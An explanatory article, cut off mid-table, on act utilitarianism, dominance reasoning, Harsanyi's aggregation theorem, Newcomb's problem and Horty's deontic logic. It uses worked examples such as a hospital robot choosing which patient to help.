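# Act utilitarianism and dominance principles in formal ethics for machines

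## What are act utilitarianism and dominance, and what would a machine do with them?

Act utilitarianism is the view in moral philosophy that an act is right if nothing else the agent could do would produce more total welfare. Its classic proponents, in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, were Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick. Dominance is a concept from decision theory, the study of rational choice when results are uncertain. One act dominates another if it does at least as well whatever happens outside the agent's control, and better in at least one case. A dominance principle forbids choosing a dominated act. In 2001 the philosopher John Horty combined the two ideas in a logic of what agents ought to do, and computer scientists have since adapted his logic to automated cars and to programs that learn by trial and error.

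### The parts of act utilitarianism

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* divides classic act utilitarianism into eleven claims, most pairs of which are logically independent. Four commitments are central, and a designer of machines could accept some of them and drop others.

Under act utilitarianism, only consequences determine whether an act is right. A promise made yesterday affects what is right today only through the effects of breaking it. This commitment, called consequentialism, leaves open which consequences matter. To use the encyclopedia's example, a theory on which an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas would be consequentialist.

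Act utilitarianism counts only consequences for welfare, meaning how well lives go for those who live them. Bentham took welfare to be pleasure and the absence of pain. Others take it to be the satisfaction of people's preferences, or a list of goods such as health and knowledge. G. E. Moore also judged acts by their consequences, but he did not restrict value to welfare and counted beauty and truth as well as pleasure.

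Act utilitarians then add up welfare across persons, giving equal weight to equal benefits, whoever receives them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Act and Rule Utilitarianism* illustrates this with a host buying ice cream. If seven guests like chocolate, three like vanilla and each would get the same pleasure, the host should buy chocolate, even if the host prefers vanilla. An act that pleases seven people a little but hurts three a lot can still be wrong, because it may produce less total welfare than an alternative. Adding welfare also requires a scale common to everyone. Offering Jones a choice can reveal what Jones prefers, but not whether that preference is stronger than Smith's, and philosophers still disagree about how to make that comparison.

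Finally, act utilitarianism requires the best total. An act that does a great deal of good is still wrong if another available act would have done more. Someone could accept everything up to this point but hold that a good enough total suffices.

Act utilitarians apply this test to each act separately. Rule utilitarians apply it to rules and call an act right if it follows a rule whose acceptance would produce the most welfare. The philosopher Richard Brandt introduced the two labels only in the late 1950s, and scholars dispute whether Bentham and Mill were act or rule utilitarians.

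### From the value of outcomes to the choice of an act

None of this yet settles what to do when the agent does not know which consequences will follow. Suppose a hospital robot receives two calls at once. Ann is in severe pain and needs her medicine. Ben wants to get out of bed and will fall if he tries it alone. A nurse may or may not look in on Ben during her round, and the robot has no influence over that. It can take the medicine to Ann, help Ben, or stay on its charging dock. With invented numbers for each patient's welfare, the problem looks like this:

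| | Nurse looks in on Ben | Nurse does not look in |
|---|---|---|
| Take medicine to Ann | Ann 6, Ben 4: total 10 | Ann 6, Ben −6: total 0 |
| Help Ben | Ann 0, Ben 4: total 4 | Ann 0, Ben 4: total 4 |
| Stay on the dock | Ann 0, Ben 4: total 4 | Ann 0, Ben −6: total −6 |

The rows are acts, the options the agent chooses between. The columns are states, ways things may turn out that the agent's choice does not determine. Each cell is the outcome of performing that act in that state. A value function assigns a number to each possible course of events, and here the number is total welfare. If the robot knew the nurse's plans, it could choose by comparing totals, going to Ann if the nurse is coming and helping Ben if she is not. Since it does not know them, it needs a further rule to rank the rows from the ranking of the cells.

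Dominance is one such rule. An act weakly dominates another if its outcome is at least as good in every state. It strictly dominates the other if its outcome is also better in at least one state, and "dominance" alone means strict dominance here. Helping Ben dominates staying on the dock because it ties in the left column (4 against 4) and is better in the right (4 against −6). Going to Ann also dominates staying on the dock, because it is better in both columns. Terms vary by author. Horty calls the strict relation "strong", while the textbook chapter *Modelling Rational Agents* uses "dominate" only for acts that are better in every state. Under that definition, helping Ben would not dominate staying on the dock, because the two tie in the left column.

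Going to Ann and helping Ben do not dominate each other, since 10 beats 4 in one column and 4 beats 0 in the other. Dominance rules out the dock and leaves the rest open. Expected utility goes further. It is the average value of an act's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. With $P(s)$ for the probability of state $s$ and $V(a,s)$ for the value of performing act $a$ in that state,

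$$EU(a) = \sum_{s} P(s)\cdot V(a,s).$$

If the chance that the nurse looks in is 0.5, going to Ann has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, helping Ben has 4, and staying on the dock has −1. If the chance is 0.3, the expected utility of going to Ann drops to 3 and helping Ben is best. Going to Ann has a higher expected utility than helping Ben only if the chance is above 0.4.

So expected utility yields an answer where dominance yields none, but it needs probabilities and a value function that does more than rank outcomes. If the 10 in the table were a 7, the outcomes would keep their rank and every dominance relation would stay the same. At even odds, however, going to Ann would be worth 3.5, which is less than helping Ben. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* makes the same point with a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella, where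 two sets of utilities that rank the outcomes identically lead to opposite choices. Someone who can rank outcomes but doesn't know how much better one is than another can use dominance but not expected utility.

According to Paul McNamara's review of *Agency and Deontic Logic*, John F. Horty prefers dominance because he thinks probabilities about outcomes are often unavailable or meaningless, especially when the outcomes depend on what other agents choose. McNamara describes this as a theory for "uncertainty" as opposed to "risk". However, Thoma notes in *Decision Theory* that some authors use "uncertainty" when an agent can still make a subjective judgement of the probabilities, and "ignorance" when it cannot. Horty has the latter condition in mind.

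How good outcomes are and how to choose among acts are separate questions, as the Prisoner's Dilemma shows. Police hold two suspects in separate rooms. If both confess, each serves five years. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the first goes free and the second serves eight. If both stay silent, each serves one. For a suspect who cares only about their own sentence, confessing dominates, because it means five years instead of eight if the partner confesses and none instead of one if the partner stays silent. Now let the value of an outcome be the combined sentence, with fewer years better. As *Modelling Rational Agents* points out, silence then dominates, because the total is eight years instead of ten if the partner confesses and two instead of eight if the partner stays silent. The principle of choice is the same in both cases, but changing the value function reverses its recommendation.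 Dominance is therefore a moral principle only when combined with a moral value function, and act utilitarians use total welfare.

Reading a table this way is valid only if the columns are independent of the rows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he had better not study. He wrongly treats passing as a state independent of what he does, when studying makes it more likely. The hospital robot would make the same mistake if the nurse watched its movements on a screen and went to whichever patient it left alone.

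If the probabilities of the states don't depend on which act the agent chooses, the two criteria cannot conflict over a dominated act. The act that dominates it does at least as well in every state and better in some, so its expected utility is at least as high, and higher if any state where it does better has a nonzero probability. The criteria can conflict when the probabilities do depend on the act, and the well-known example is Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box if she foresaw that the agent would take only that box, and nothing if she foresaw that the agent would also take an open box holding a thousand dollars. Taking both boxes dominates because it yields a thousand dollars more in either state. But taking only the closed box is strong evidence that it holds the million, so it has the higher expected utility if the agent uses probabilities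 conditional on its own choice. Causal decision theorists instead use probabilities that reflect only what an act causes, not what it is evidence of, and they recommend taking both boxes, as dominance does.

Utilitarians also disagree about whether to judge an act by its expected or its actual consequences. Suppose the odds are even, the robot goes to Ann, the nurse never comes and Ben falls. Going to Ann had the best expected result, but helping Ben would have had the best actual one. The Stanford encyclopedia's *Consequentialism* gives a human example, in which Alice buys a runaway teenager a bus ticket home and the teenager dies in a freak accident on the way. Utilitarians who judge by actual consequences conclude that Alice acted wrongly but is not to blame. Those who judge by the consequences she could have expected conclude that she acted rightly.

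The first group has a good reply to the objection that nobody can know actual consequences in advance, at least for people. They say total welfare determines which acts are right, but people need not decide by calculating it, just as physics governs a golf ball's flight but golfers don't calculate forces. A machine's designer must also choose a decision method, because a machine has to compute something before it acts. That is a reason to use expected consequences, and Thoma reports that many consequentialists think agents ought to maximise expected moral goodness anyway. But if the machine's estimates are bad enough, a convinced utilitarian might give it a few simple rules and no welfare calculations.

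### Machine ethics and deontic logic

Dennis and Slavkovik (2018), in *Machines That Know Right And Cannot Do Wrong*, describe the aim of machine ethics as enabling autonomous systems to uphold the ethical, legal and social norms of their surroundings. They argue that this need is fairly new because dangerous machines used to work in spaces closed to the public, whereas automated cars and care robots move among people. A designer can work top-down, by choosing a moral theory and programming the machine to apply it, or bottom-up, by giving the machine examples of good and bad choices to learn from. Hybrid approaches combine the two.

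*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) points out an obvious difficulty with the top-down route, which is that there is no widely accepted ethical theory to program. Consequentialist theories, which include utilitarianism, have nonetheless thrived alongside machine learning, according to the survey *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025). The two fit well because much of machine learning already consists of maximizing some number.

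*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also questions whether machine ethics has a coherent subject. On a weak reading, "having an ethics" means something nobody would normally think sufficient. On a strong reading, machine ethics is about artificial moral agents, which may not yet exist. The criteria in the table are compatible with the weak reading, because they require an agent with several options and a value for each outcome, but not that anyone could blame the agent for what it does.

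Deontic logic is the logic of obligation, permission and prohibition. Obligation is usually the basic notion, and the other two are defined from it. An act is forbidden if avoiding it is obligatory, and permitted if avoiding it is not obligatory. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2022), in *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems*, trace the many existing systems back to Georg Henrik von Wright's "Standard Deontic Logic". They want such a logic for machines because the numbers inside a trained agent are hard to read. Their example is an automated vehicle that is permitted to put others at risk to reduce the risk to its own passengers. Other drivers would want to know this, but a list of rewards and probabilities would not tell them clearly.

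An act is optimal if no other available act beats it under the criterion in use, and an agent ought to bring about whatever all its optimal acts guarantee. Under dominance, the hospital robot's optimal acts are going to Ann and helping Ben. Both involve leaving the dock, so the robot ought to leave the dock, but it has no obligation to choose Ann over Ben. Under expected utility with even odds, going to Ann is the only optimal act, so the robot ought to take her the medicine. Horty's dominance act utilitarianism uses the dominance criterion, while its successor, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's expected act utilitarianism, uses expected utility.

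### Two meanings of "utilitarian"

Both names suggest more moral content than the theories contain. McNamara calls Horty's account utilitarian, then immediately corrects this to consequentialist. In its models, each history (one complete possible course of events) has a number that fixes its rank, and the number need not measure anyone's welfare. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas write that neither logic commits itself to a particular ethical framework, and that both are called "utilitarian" only because they evaluate the utility of histories. In their own system, the value of a history might be a sum of the rewards that a programmer has assigned to various situations, with later rewards counting for less.

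The meaning of "utility" has shifted in the same way. For Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick, it measured pleasure or happiness. Contemporary decision theorists mostly use it as a measure of preference, so that one outcome has more utility for an agent than another if and only if the agent prefers it.

A delivery robot whose value function counts only parcels fits the formal definition of act utilitarianism. If its only optimal act is to cross a playground at speed, then in the logic it ought to do so. An act utilitarian in Bentham's sense would object, because the value function leaves out the children's welfare.

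Since the numbers attach to whole histories, a designer can also give a lower value to every history in which the machine breaks a promise, whether or not anybody suffers for it. Some philosophers have argued that any plausible moral theory could be put in consequentialist form in a similar way, though others dispute this. Objections to adding up welfare therefore don't refute the formal theories, and someone who thinks that promises matter in themselves can use the same logic with different values.

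## What justifies maximising total welfare and rejecting dominated acts?

A designer who wants the numbers in the robot's table to measure total welfare needs a reason to add welfare up. The classical utilitarians gave reasons for most of their view but hardly any for that step. Jeremy Bentham simply told his readers to sum an act's good and bad tendencies over everyone it affects and "Take the balance." Henry Sidgwick argued that nobody's good matters more than anybody else's from the point of view of the universe, so a reasonable person should aim at good in general. J. J. C. Smart, a twentieth-century act utilitarian, did not claim to prove the view. He addressed people who already felt benevolent towards everyone and argued that they should judge acts rather than rules, because keeping a rule when breaking it would do more good is "rule worship".

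None of this shows that addition is the right way to combine people's welfare. Someone as impartial as Sidgwick could instead rank outcomes by how the worst-off person fares, or give extra weight to people who are badly off. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves finds no attempt in Bentham to justify summing in particular. In *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) say that Mill and Sidgwick took summing for granted, and they credit the economist John Harsanyi with the first compelling arguments for it. His best-known argument, from 1955, concerns only how to combine welfare, so it does not address the objection that a larger total may require violating somebody's rights.

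### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi's theorem is about lotteries, meaning lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Take a fixed group of people. For each person there is a ranking of how good the lotteries are for that person, and there is one overall ranking of how good they are morally. (Harsanyi himself wrote about preferences, but the argument is the same.) He assumed that every one of these rankings satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had developed in the 1940s. In a common formulation there are four:

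- **Completeness:** of any two lotteries, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** if A is better than B, then mixing the same chance of C into both leaves A's mixture better.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B better than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse.

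If a ranking of lotteries satisfies these axioms, there is a utility function for which one lottery ranks above another exactly when its expected utility is higher. The function's zero and unit are arbitrary, like those of the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales.

Harsanyi's remaining assumption connects the personal rankings to the overall one. By the Pareto principle, if one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. Given all this, the overall value $W$ of any lottery $p$ must have the form

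$$W(p) = a_1U_1(p) + a_2U_2(p) + \dots + a_nU_n(p) + b,$$

where $U_i$ is person $i$'s utility function, the weights $a_i$ are positive and $b$ is a constant. How much of the Pareto principle one accepts determines what one learns about the weights, as Pivato, in *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem*, sets out. Suppose one accepts only that lotteries equally good for everyone are equally good overall. The formula still holds, but some weights could be negative, so that a benefit to one person would make things worse. The full principle excludes that.

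The hospital robot's two patients can illustrate why the formula has to be a sum. The derivation follows one by Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, who use fruit instead of medical care. On Ann's scale, getting her medicine at once has utility 1 and going without has utility 0. If a late dose is exactly as good for her as an 80% chance of getting it at once and a 20% chance of going without, it has utility 0.8. On Ben's scale, a walk in the garden has utility 1, a day in bed 0 and a day in his chair 0.5.

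The overall scale assigns 1 to both patients getting their best outcome and 0 to both getting their worst. Suppose it assigns 0.6 to Ann getting her best and Ben his worst, and 0.4 to the reverse. What is the overall value, $x$, of a late dose for Ann together with a day in the chair for Ben?

If Ben stays in bed regardless, only Ann's outcome varies, so by the Pareto principle the overall ranking must follow hers. A late dose for Ann with Ben in bed is therefore as good as an 80% chance of the outcome valued at 0.6 and a 20% chance of the outcome valued at 0, which comes to 0.48. By the same reasoning, a day in the chair for Ben while Ann goes without is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

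Now compare two ways of letting a coin decide:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Fortunes linked | Ann late dose, Ben chair | Ann no dose, Ben bed |
| Fortunes opposed | Ann late dose, Ben bed | Ann no dose, Ben chair |

Ann has an even chance of a late dose in both rows, and Ben has an even chance of the chair in both. Neither row is better for anyone, so by the Pareto principle the two are equally good overall. The top row has an expected value of 0.5$x$, and the bottom row has 0.5 × 0.48 + 0.5 × 0.2. Therefore $x$ = 0.48 + 0.2 = 0.68, which is the weighted sum 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5. The same comparison works with other numbers and, if repeated, with more people. The argument assumes that any outcome for Ann can occur alongside any outcome for Ben. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk think this assumption is harmless, since an ethical theory can cover cases that are merely possible.

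Someone who cares about equality will object to the step with the coin. If the patients' fortunes are linked, they do well or badly together, whereas if their fortunes are opposed, exactly one of them is certain to miss out. A person who thinks equality good in itself may therefore prefer the top row, even though each patient's own prospects are the same in both. As Greaves notes, such a person has a principled reason to reject the Pareto principle for lotteries. I think most of the argument rests on this principle, since the expected utility axioms alone don't connect the two rows. However, *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that when the principle only nearly holds, the overall ranking is still close to a weighted sum.

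### Equal weights

The weights 0.6 and 0.4 don't mean that Ann counts for more than Ben, because the unit on each patient's scale was arbitrary. If Ann's scale runs from 0 to 6 and Ben's from 0 to 4, equal weights give the same overall ranking. Harsanyi later proposed choosing the scales so that the weights are equal, but Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, object that no assumption of the theorem justifies this choice. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) points out that, in a more general version of the theorem, equal weights have no significance unless the sizes of the utility numbers already mean something.

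Two further assumptions close the gap. Levels of welfare must be comparable between people, so that it makes sense to say that Ben is now as well off as Ann was yesterday. And the overall ranking must be impartial, in the sense that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level. Let $U_A$ and $U_B$ be Ann's and Ben's utilities with the weights built in, and let $v$ and $w$ be any two levels of welfare. Impartiality implies

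$$U_A(w) + U_B(v) = U_A(v) + U_B(w),$$

and therefore $U_B(v) - U_B(w) = U_A(v) - U_A(w)$. Raising someone from $w$ to $v$ adds the same amount to the total whoever it is, which is what equal weight means.

Harsanyi also argued for equal weights more directly, with his impartial-observer theorem. He identified the moral ranking with the preferences of a rational and sympathetic observer who has an equal chance of being anyone in the group. This observer maximises expected utility and so ranks outcomes by the average of everyone's utilities. John Rawls rejected the equal probabilities. He thought that people who did not know their place in society should choose the arrangement in which the worst position is as good as possible.

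By entering 6 for Ann's relief from pain and −6 for Ben's fall in the hospital table, the designer has in effect already decided how the two patients' gains and losses compare. The theorem requires this comparison as an extra premise.

### Do the theorem's numbers measure welfare?

Amartya Sen, and later John Weymark, accepted Harsanyi's mathematics but denied that his conclusion is utilitarianism. Utilitarians add up welfare, whereas Harsanyi added up numbers constructed from rankings of lotteries, and the two sums can rank outcomes differently. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their welfare. If Ann and Ben both have 5 units of welfare, their utilities sum to about 4.5. If Ann has 10 and Ben has 0, the sum is about 3.2. Total welfare is 10 either way, so a utilitarian is indifferent, but ranking by summed utility favours the equal outcome. This ranking satisfies all of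 Harsanyi's assumptions, along with impartiality. It is a form of prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk concede that Sen is right and identify the missing premise as Bernoulli's hypothesis, that one prospect is at least as good for a person as another exactly when its expected welfare is at least as high. The hypothesis seems hard to believe at first, because it implies that keeping a moderate amount of welfare is no better than taking an even chance of doubling it or losing it all. They suggest defending it indirectly, on the grounds that impartiality already requires everyone's utility to depend on welfare in the same way, so there is one correct attitude to risk, and risk neutrality is the symmetrical choice. This makes neutrality less arbitrary than its rivals, but a prioritarian can reasonably ask why symmetry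 should settle which attitude is correct.

Greaves replies that Sen's objection has less content than it seems to. In her view, before decision theory, people could say which of two lives went better, but "how much better" had no definite meaning. She compares this to boxes in a warehouse. Anyone can see which box is bigger, but "twice the size" could mean twice the height or twice the volume. If the amounts were indeterminate, Harsanyi was free to define them by gambles, and his theorem supports utilitarianism on that definition.

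Her reply is weaker if another way of measuring welfare is better justified. Health economists, for instance, measure amounts of welfare without using gambles, by asking how many years in poor health would be as good as one year in good health. Mongin and Pivato take a middle position. They hold that Sen showed only that Harsanyi's numbers might not measure welfare, and that further axioms can ensure that they do. One then has to judge those axioms on their merits.

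Whoever is right, the theorem connects attitudes to risk with attitudes to inequality. Suppose a designer thinks it better for a person to have a moderate amount of welfare for certain than an even chance of double or nothing. Given the theorem's assumptions and impartiality, the designer must also prefer dividing a fixed total of welfare equally between two people to giving it all to one. A designer who is neutral about the gamble must also be neutral about how the total is divided.

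### Diamond's lottery

In 1967, Peter Diamond objected to a different part of the argument, the assumption that the overall ranking obeys expected utility theory. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, present his objection with two patients who have an equal claim to a single donated kidney. Many people think it would be better to toss a coin than simply to pick a patient.

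| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | Patient 1 gets the kidney | Patient 2 gets the kidney |
| Pick patient 1 | Patient 1 gets the kidney | Patient 1 gets the kidney |

The outcome is equally good whichever patient gets the kidney, so the two rows are equally good in each column. Any theory that values a gamble only by the values of its outcomes must therefore rank them as equally good. If the coin toss is better, expected utility theory is wrong about the overall ranking, and so is the principle that acts with equally good outcomes in every state are equally good. This would not count against the Pareto principle, which does not apply here because tossing the coin is better for patient 2 and worse for patient 1.

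The usual reply, defended by John Broome among others, is that the table omits how the patient was chosen. Getting a kidney after a fair toss is a different outcome from getting it because a doctor picked you. If unfair treatment harms the patient who loses out, that harm should count in the patient's welfare, and the coin toss then has the higher total. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this but point out that it leaves open how exactly to redescribe the outcomes, and whether one can do so without contradiction. Also, if a defender may always split an outcome according to how it came about, no choice can violate dominance, so one needs to decide beforehand which differences between outcomes count. For example, a robot whose value function counts only who gets treated will assign no penalty to always serving equal claimants in alphabetical order.

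Bradley and Stefánsson prefer a theory on which chances can be good for people. If an even chance of the kidney is worth more to a patient than half the value of the kidney, then adding up the value of each patient's prospects favours tossing a coin for it. This theory still adds up value across people but gives up expected utility theory for individuals. Giving that up does not mean abandoning Harsanyi's approach altogether. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020) proved a theorem similar to his in which neither the personal rankings nor the overall one has to satisfy any of the expected utility axioms, and they regard the resulting rankings as utilitarian in flavour.

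### The sure-thing principle

The argument for rejecting dominated acts needs no comparison between people. Leonard Savage, a statistician, illustrated it in 1954 with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property before a presidential election. He would buy if he knew the Republican would win, and also if he knew the Democrat would win, so he should buy even though he doesn't know who will win. Horty uses this kind of reasoning in his logic, with other agents' choices in place of the election.

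Savage called the idea the sure-thing principle, and the axiom he based on it is stronger than dominance. If two acts have the same outcome in some states, a preference between them may not depend on what that shared outcome is. Maximising expected utility respects dominance, as the previous section explained, when the probabilities of the states don't depend on the act. It then satisfies the stronger axiom too, as one can see by subtracting one act's expected utility from another's:

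$$EU(a) - EU(b) = \sum_s P(s)\,[V(a,s) - V(b,s)].$$

In a state where the acts have the same outcome, the bracket is zero, so the shared outcome doesn't affect the comparison. Savage also proved a result in the other direction. As Mongin and Pivato explain, an agent whose preferences satisfy his seven axioms chooses as if it assigned a probability to every state and maximised expected utility, even if nobody gave it any probabilities.

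Many people's preferences violate the stronger axiom. Maurice Allais devised the best-known example in 1953, and a common version uses a draw from a hundred numbered tickets:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people choose A, the certain million, over B, and many of them also choose D over C. Yet the two choices differ only in the last column, where both acts in each pair have the same outcome. By Savage's axiom, anyone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D.

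Someone can defend the common pattern without defending a dominated act, because no act here dominates its alternative. Rank-dependent theories permit the pattern by letting an agent give extra weight to bad outcomes, and they still respect dominance. A critic of expected utility can therefore accept dominance. Diamond's kidney case remains a problem for both expected utility and dominance.

### Dominance across persons

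The Pareto principle in Harsanyi's proof has the same form as dominance, with people in place of states. Bradley and Stefánsson define the two conditions side by side. To compare acts by dominance, one checks whether an act's outcome is at least as good in every state. To compare them by the Pareto principle, one checks whether its prospects are at least as good for every person. Here is the hospital case again, with each patient's expected welfare at even odds that the nurse looks in:

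| | Ann | Ben | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take medicine to Ann | 6 | −1 | 5 |
| Help Ben | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Stay on the dock | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Compared with staying on the dock, going to Ann is better for her and no worse for Ben, and helping Ben is better for him and no worse for Ann. So the Pareto principle, like dominance, rules out staying on the dock but leaves the other two acts unranked. Adding welfare across people decides between them, as averaging across states did before.

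The Pareto principle and dominance can conflict when people disagree about the facts. Suppose the robot could arrange a swap of treatment slots. If the nurse looks in, Ann gains 2 units of welfare and Ben loses 3. If she doesn't, Ben gains 2 and Ann loses 3. Ann is 90% sure that the nurse will look in, and Ben is 90% sure that she won't. By their own estimates, each has an expected gain of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5, so the Pareto principle favours the swap. But total welfare falls by 1 whether or not the nurse looks in, so dominance rules the swap out.

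Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that this problem is general. Mongin and Pivato state a version in which two people and the overall ranking all satisfy Savage's axioms, the Pareto principle holds, and the two people agree about at least one pair of prospects. Under these conditions, if the two people have different utility functions, they must have identical probabilities. Since people with different interests tend to have different beliefs, Harsanyi's theorem does not apply to ordinary disagreement. One solution, which Greaves attributes to Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, is to defer to people's tastes but not their empirical beliefs. A robot can do this by using its own probability for the nurse when it assesses both patients' prospects. Their expected gains from the swap then always sum to −1, so the swap can no longer look good for both.

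Gustafsson, Spears and Zuber (2023) base a proof on the parallel in *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance*. They assume weak forms of dominance over states and over people, together with some other axioms, and derive the ranking of policies by expected total welfare, including policies that change how many people exist. Horty doesn't go this far, because he declines to average over states. He could still accept Harsanyi's argument for adding across people, because it relies on imagined lotteries with known odds, such as coin tosses, and doesn't require knowing how likely the nurse is to look in.

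### When the state depends on the act

Dominance reasoning fails when the agent's choice affects which state obtains. Suppose a cyclist has a $500 bicycle and is considering a $20 lock:

| | Bicycle stolen | Bicycle not stolen |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the lock | −$520 | −$20 |
| Don't buy it | −$500 | $0 |

Not buying the lock appears to dominate because it saves $20 in both columns, but the lock makes theft less likely. If the chance of theft is 30% without the lock and 2% with it, the average total cost is $150 without the lock and $30 with it. The student from the previous section made the same mistake when he decided not to study. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* uses his case to show why an adequate table needs states that are independent of the acts.

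To repair the table, the cyclist can use states that the lock does not influence:

| | A thief comes who can cut the lock (2%) | A thief comes who can't (28%) | No thief comes (70%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the lock | −$520 | −$20 | −$20 |
| Don't buy it | −$500 | −$500 | $0 |

The expected costs are still $30 and $150, but neither act now dominates, because the lock is much better in the middle column. The repair works only if thieves come equally often whether or not they see a lock. Otherwise the cyclist would need a different set of states again.

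### Newcomb's problem

Buying a lock both causes theft to be less likely and is evidence that theft is less likely. Nozick (1969), in *Newcomb’s Problem and Two Principles of Choice*, discussed a case in which causation and evidence come apart, the choice between one box and two from the previous section. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the full payoffs are these:

| | Predicted: closed box only | Predicted: both boxes |
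|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Taking both boxes dominates taking only the closed one. But suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. If we use probabilities conditional on the choice, taking only the closed box has an expected value of $990,000, and taking both has an expected value of $11,000. With these payoffs, taking only the closed box has the higher expected value whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

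Many readers who wrote to Scientific American (1974) about the puzzle thought dominance did not apply, because it requires that the states be probabilistically independent of the acts, and whether the million is in the box is correlated with what the agent does. Causal decision theorists reply that dominance requires only causal independence, which holds here because nothing the agent does now can change a past prediction. Let $q$ be the probability that the million is already in the box. Taking one box is then worth $q$ × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth exactly $1,000 more, whatever $q$ is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this calculation to a 1972 letter from Robert Stalnaker to David Lewis. Stalnaker proposed using the probability that the million *would* be there *if* the agent took both boxes, instead of its probability given that the agent takes both.

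The case for causal independence looks stronger in a more realistic example. Suppose a gene causes both an illness and a fondness for chewing gum, and chewing gum is harmless. Refusing gum might be evidence that a person lacks the gene, but it would not change their genes, so someone who enjoys gum has no reason to refuse it. Defenders of taking one box in Newcomb's problem reply that people who do so end up richer. Causal theorists respond that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that even someone who gets the million could have had another thousand by taking both boxes.

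Causal theorists can still agree that it is rational to become an agent who takes one box, if one can do so before the prediction. A machine's designer is often in that position, because the designer chooses the decision rule before anyone tries to predict what the machine will do. A choice can also be evidence of something it doesn't influence when two agents reason alike, as in the encyclopedia's example of a Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins. Each suspect's choice is strong evidence of the other's but has no influence on it. Two robots running the same program would reason more alike than any two people. In cases like the nurse's round, where she neither predicts nor watches the robot, the states are independent in both senses and the dispute makes no difference.

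### Pairs that dominance leaves unranked

Even in a sound table, dominance leaves many pairs of acts unranked, which violates the completeness axiom that Harsanyi assumed. One act weakly dominates another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every assignment of probabilities to the states. If it did worse in even one state, an agent who was certain of that state would prefer the other act. Dominance therefore ranks fewer pairs as the number of states grows. Suppose each of two acts is equally likely to be the better one in any given state, independently of the other states. The chance that one act dominates the other is then one in two with two states and one in 512 with ten.

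A remote possibility can also remove dominance. In the original table, helping Ben dominates staying on the dock. It no longer does if we add a state in which the robot's arm jams and hurts him, even if the chance of a jam is one in a billion. Expected utility would barely change. Stochastic dominance, which compares acts by their chances of reaching each level of value, ranks some pairs that ordinary dominance cannot, but it needs probabilities.

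Two acts can be unranked without being equally good. If they were equally good, any improvement to one would make it the better act. But suppose going to Ann has totals of 10 and 0, and helping Ben has totals of 4 and 4. Neither act dominates the other, and this remains true if the totals for going to Ann rise to 11 and 1.

The undominated acts can also include some that are not best under any probabilities. Suppose the robot can wait in the corridor between the two rooms, for a total of 5 if the nurse looks in and 1 if she doesn't. Waiting beats helping Ben if she looks in and beats going to Ann if she doesn't, so neither act dominates it. But helping Ben has a higher expected utility than waiting if the chance that she looks in is 0.4 or less, and going to Ann does if the chance is greater. A robot that avoids only dominated acts may therefore wait, even though one of the other acts always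 has a higher expected utility.

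## How does dominance become a logic of what an agent ought to do?

The hospital table simply listed acts, states and outcomes. John Horty derives all three from a model of time and choice. He published the theory in 1996 and expanded it into the book *Agency and Deontic Logic* in 2001. He needed the model because obligations usually concern results. A nurse might say that the robot ought to make sure Ben doesn't fall, and a logic of obligation has to specify when such a sentence is true and what follows from it.

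### Branching time

Horty starts from a picture of an open future that goes back to the logician Arthur Prior. Moments form a tree that branches towards the future but never towards the past. A history is one complete path through the tree, and $H_m$ is the set of all histories that pass through the moment $m$. "Ben will fall" may be true on one history in $H_m$ and false on another, so a sentence has a truth value only relative to a moment and a history, written $m/h$. A sentence is settled at $m$ if it is true on every history in $H_m$.

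Nuel Belnap and his colleagues added agents. At each moment, an agent's available acts are sets of histories that divide up $H_m$, so that each history belongs to exactly one act. By performing an act, the agent rules out every history outside that set but does not select one from inside it. As McNamara points out, acts in this sense are instantaneous constraints on the future, and the model contains no intentions.

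If each combination of choices leads to a single history, the hospital has six histories at the moment of the two calls:

| | Nurse looks in on Ben | Nurse does not look in |
|---|---|---|
| Take medicine to Ann | $h_1$: 10 | $h_2$: 0 |
| Help Ben | $h_3$: 4 | $h_4$: 4 |
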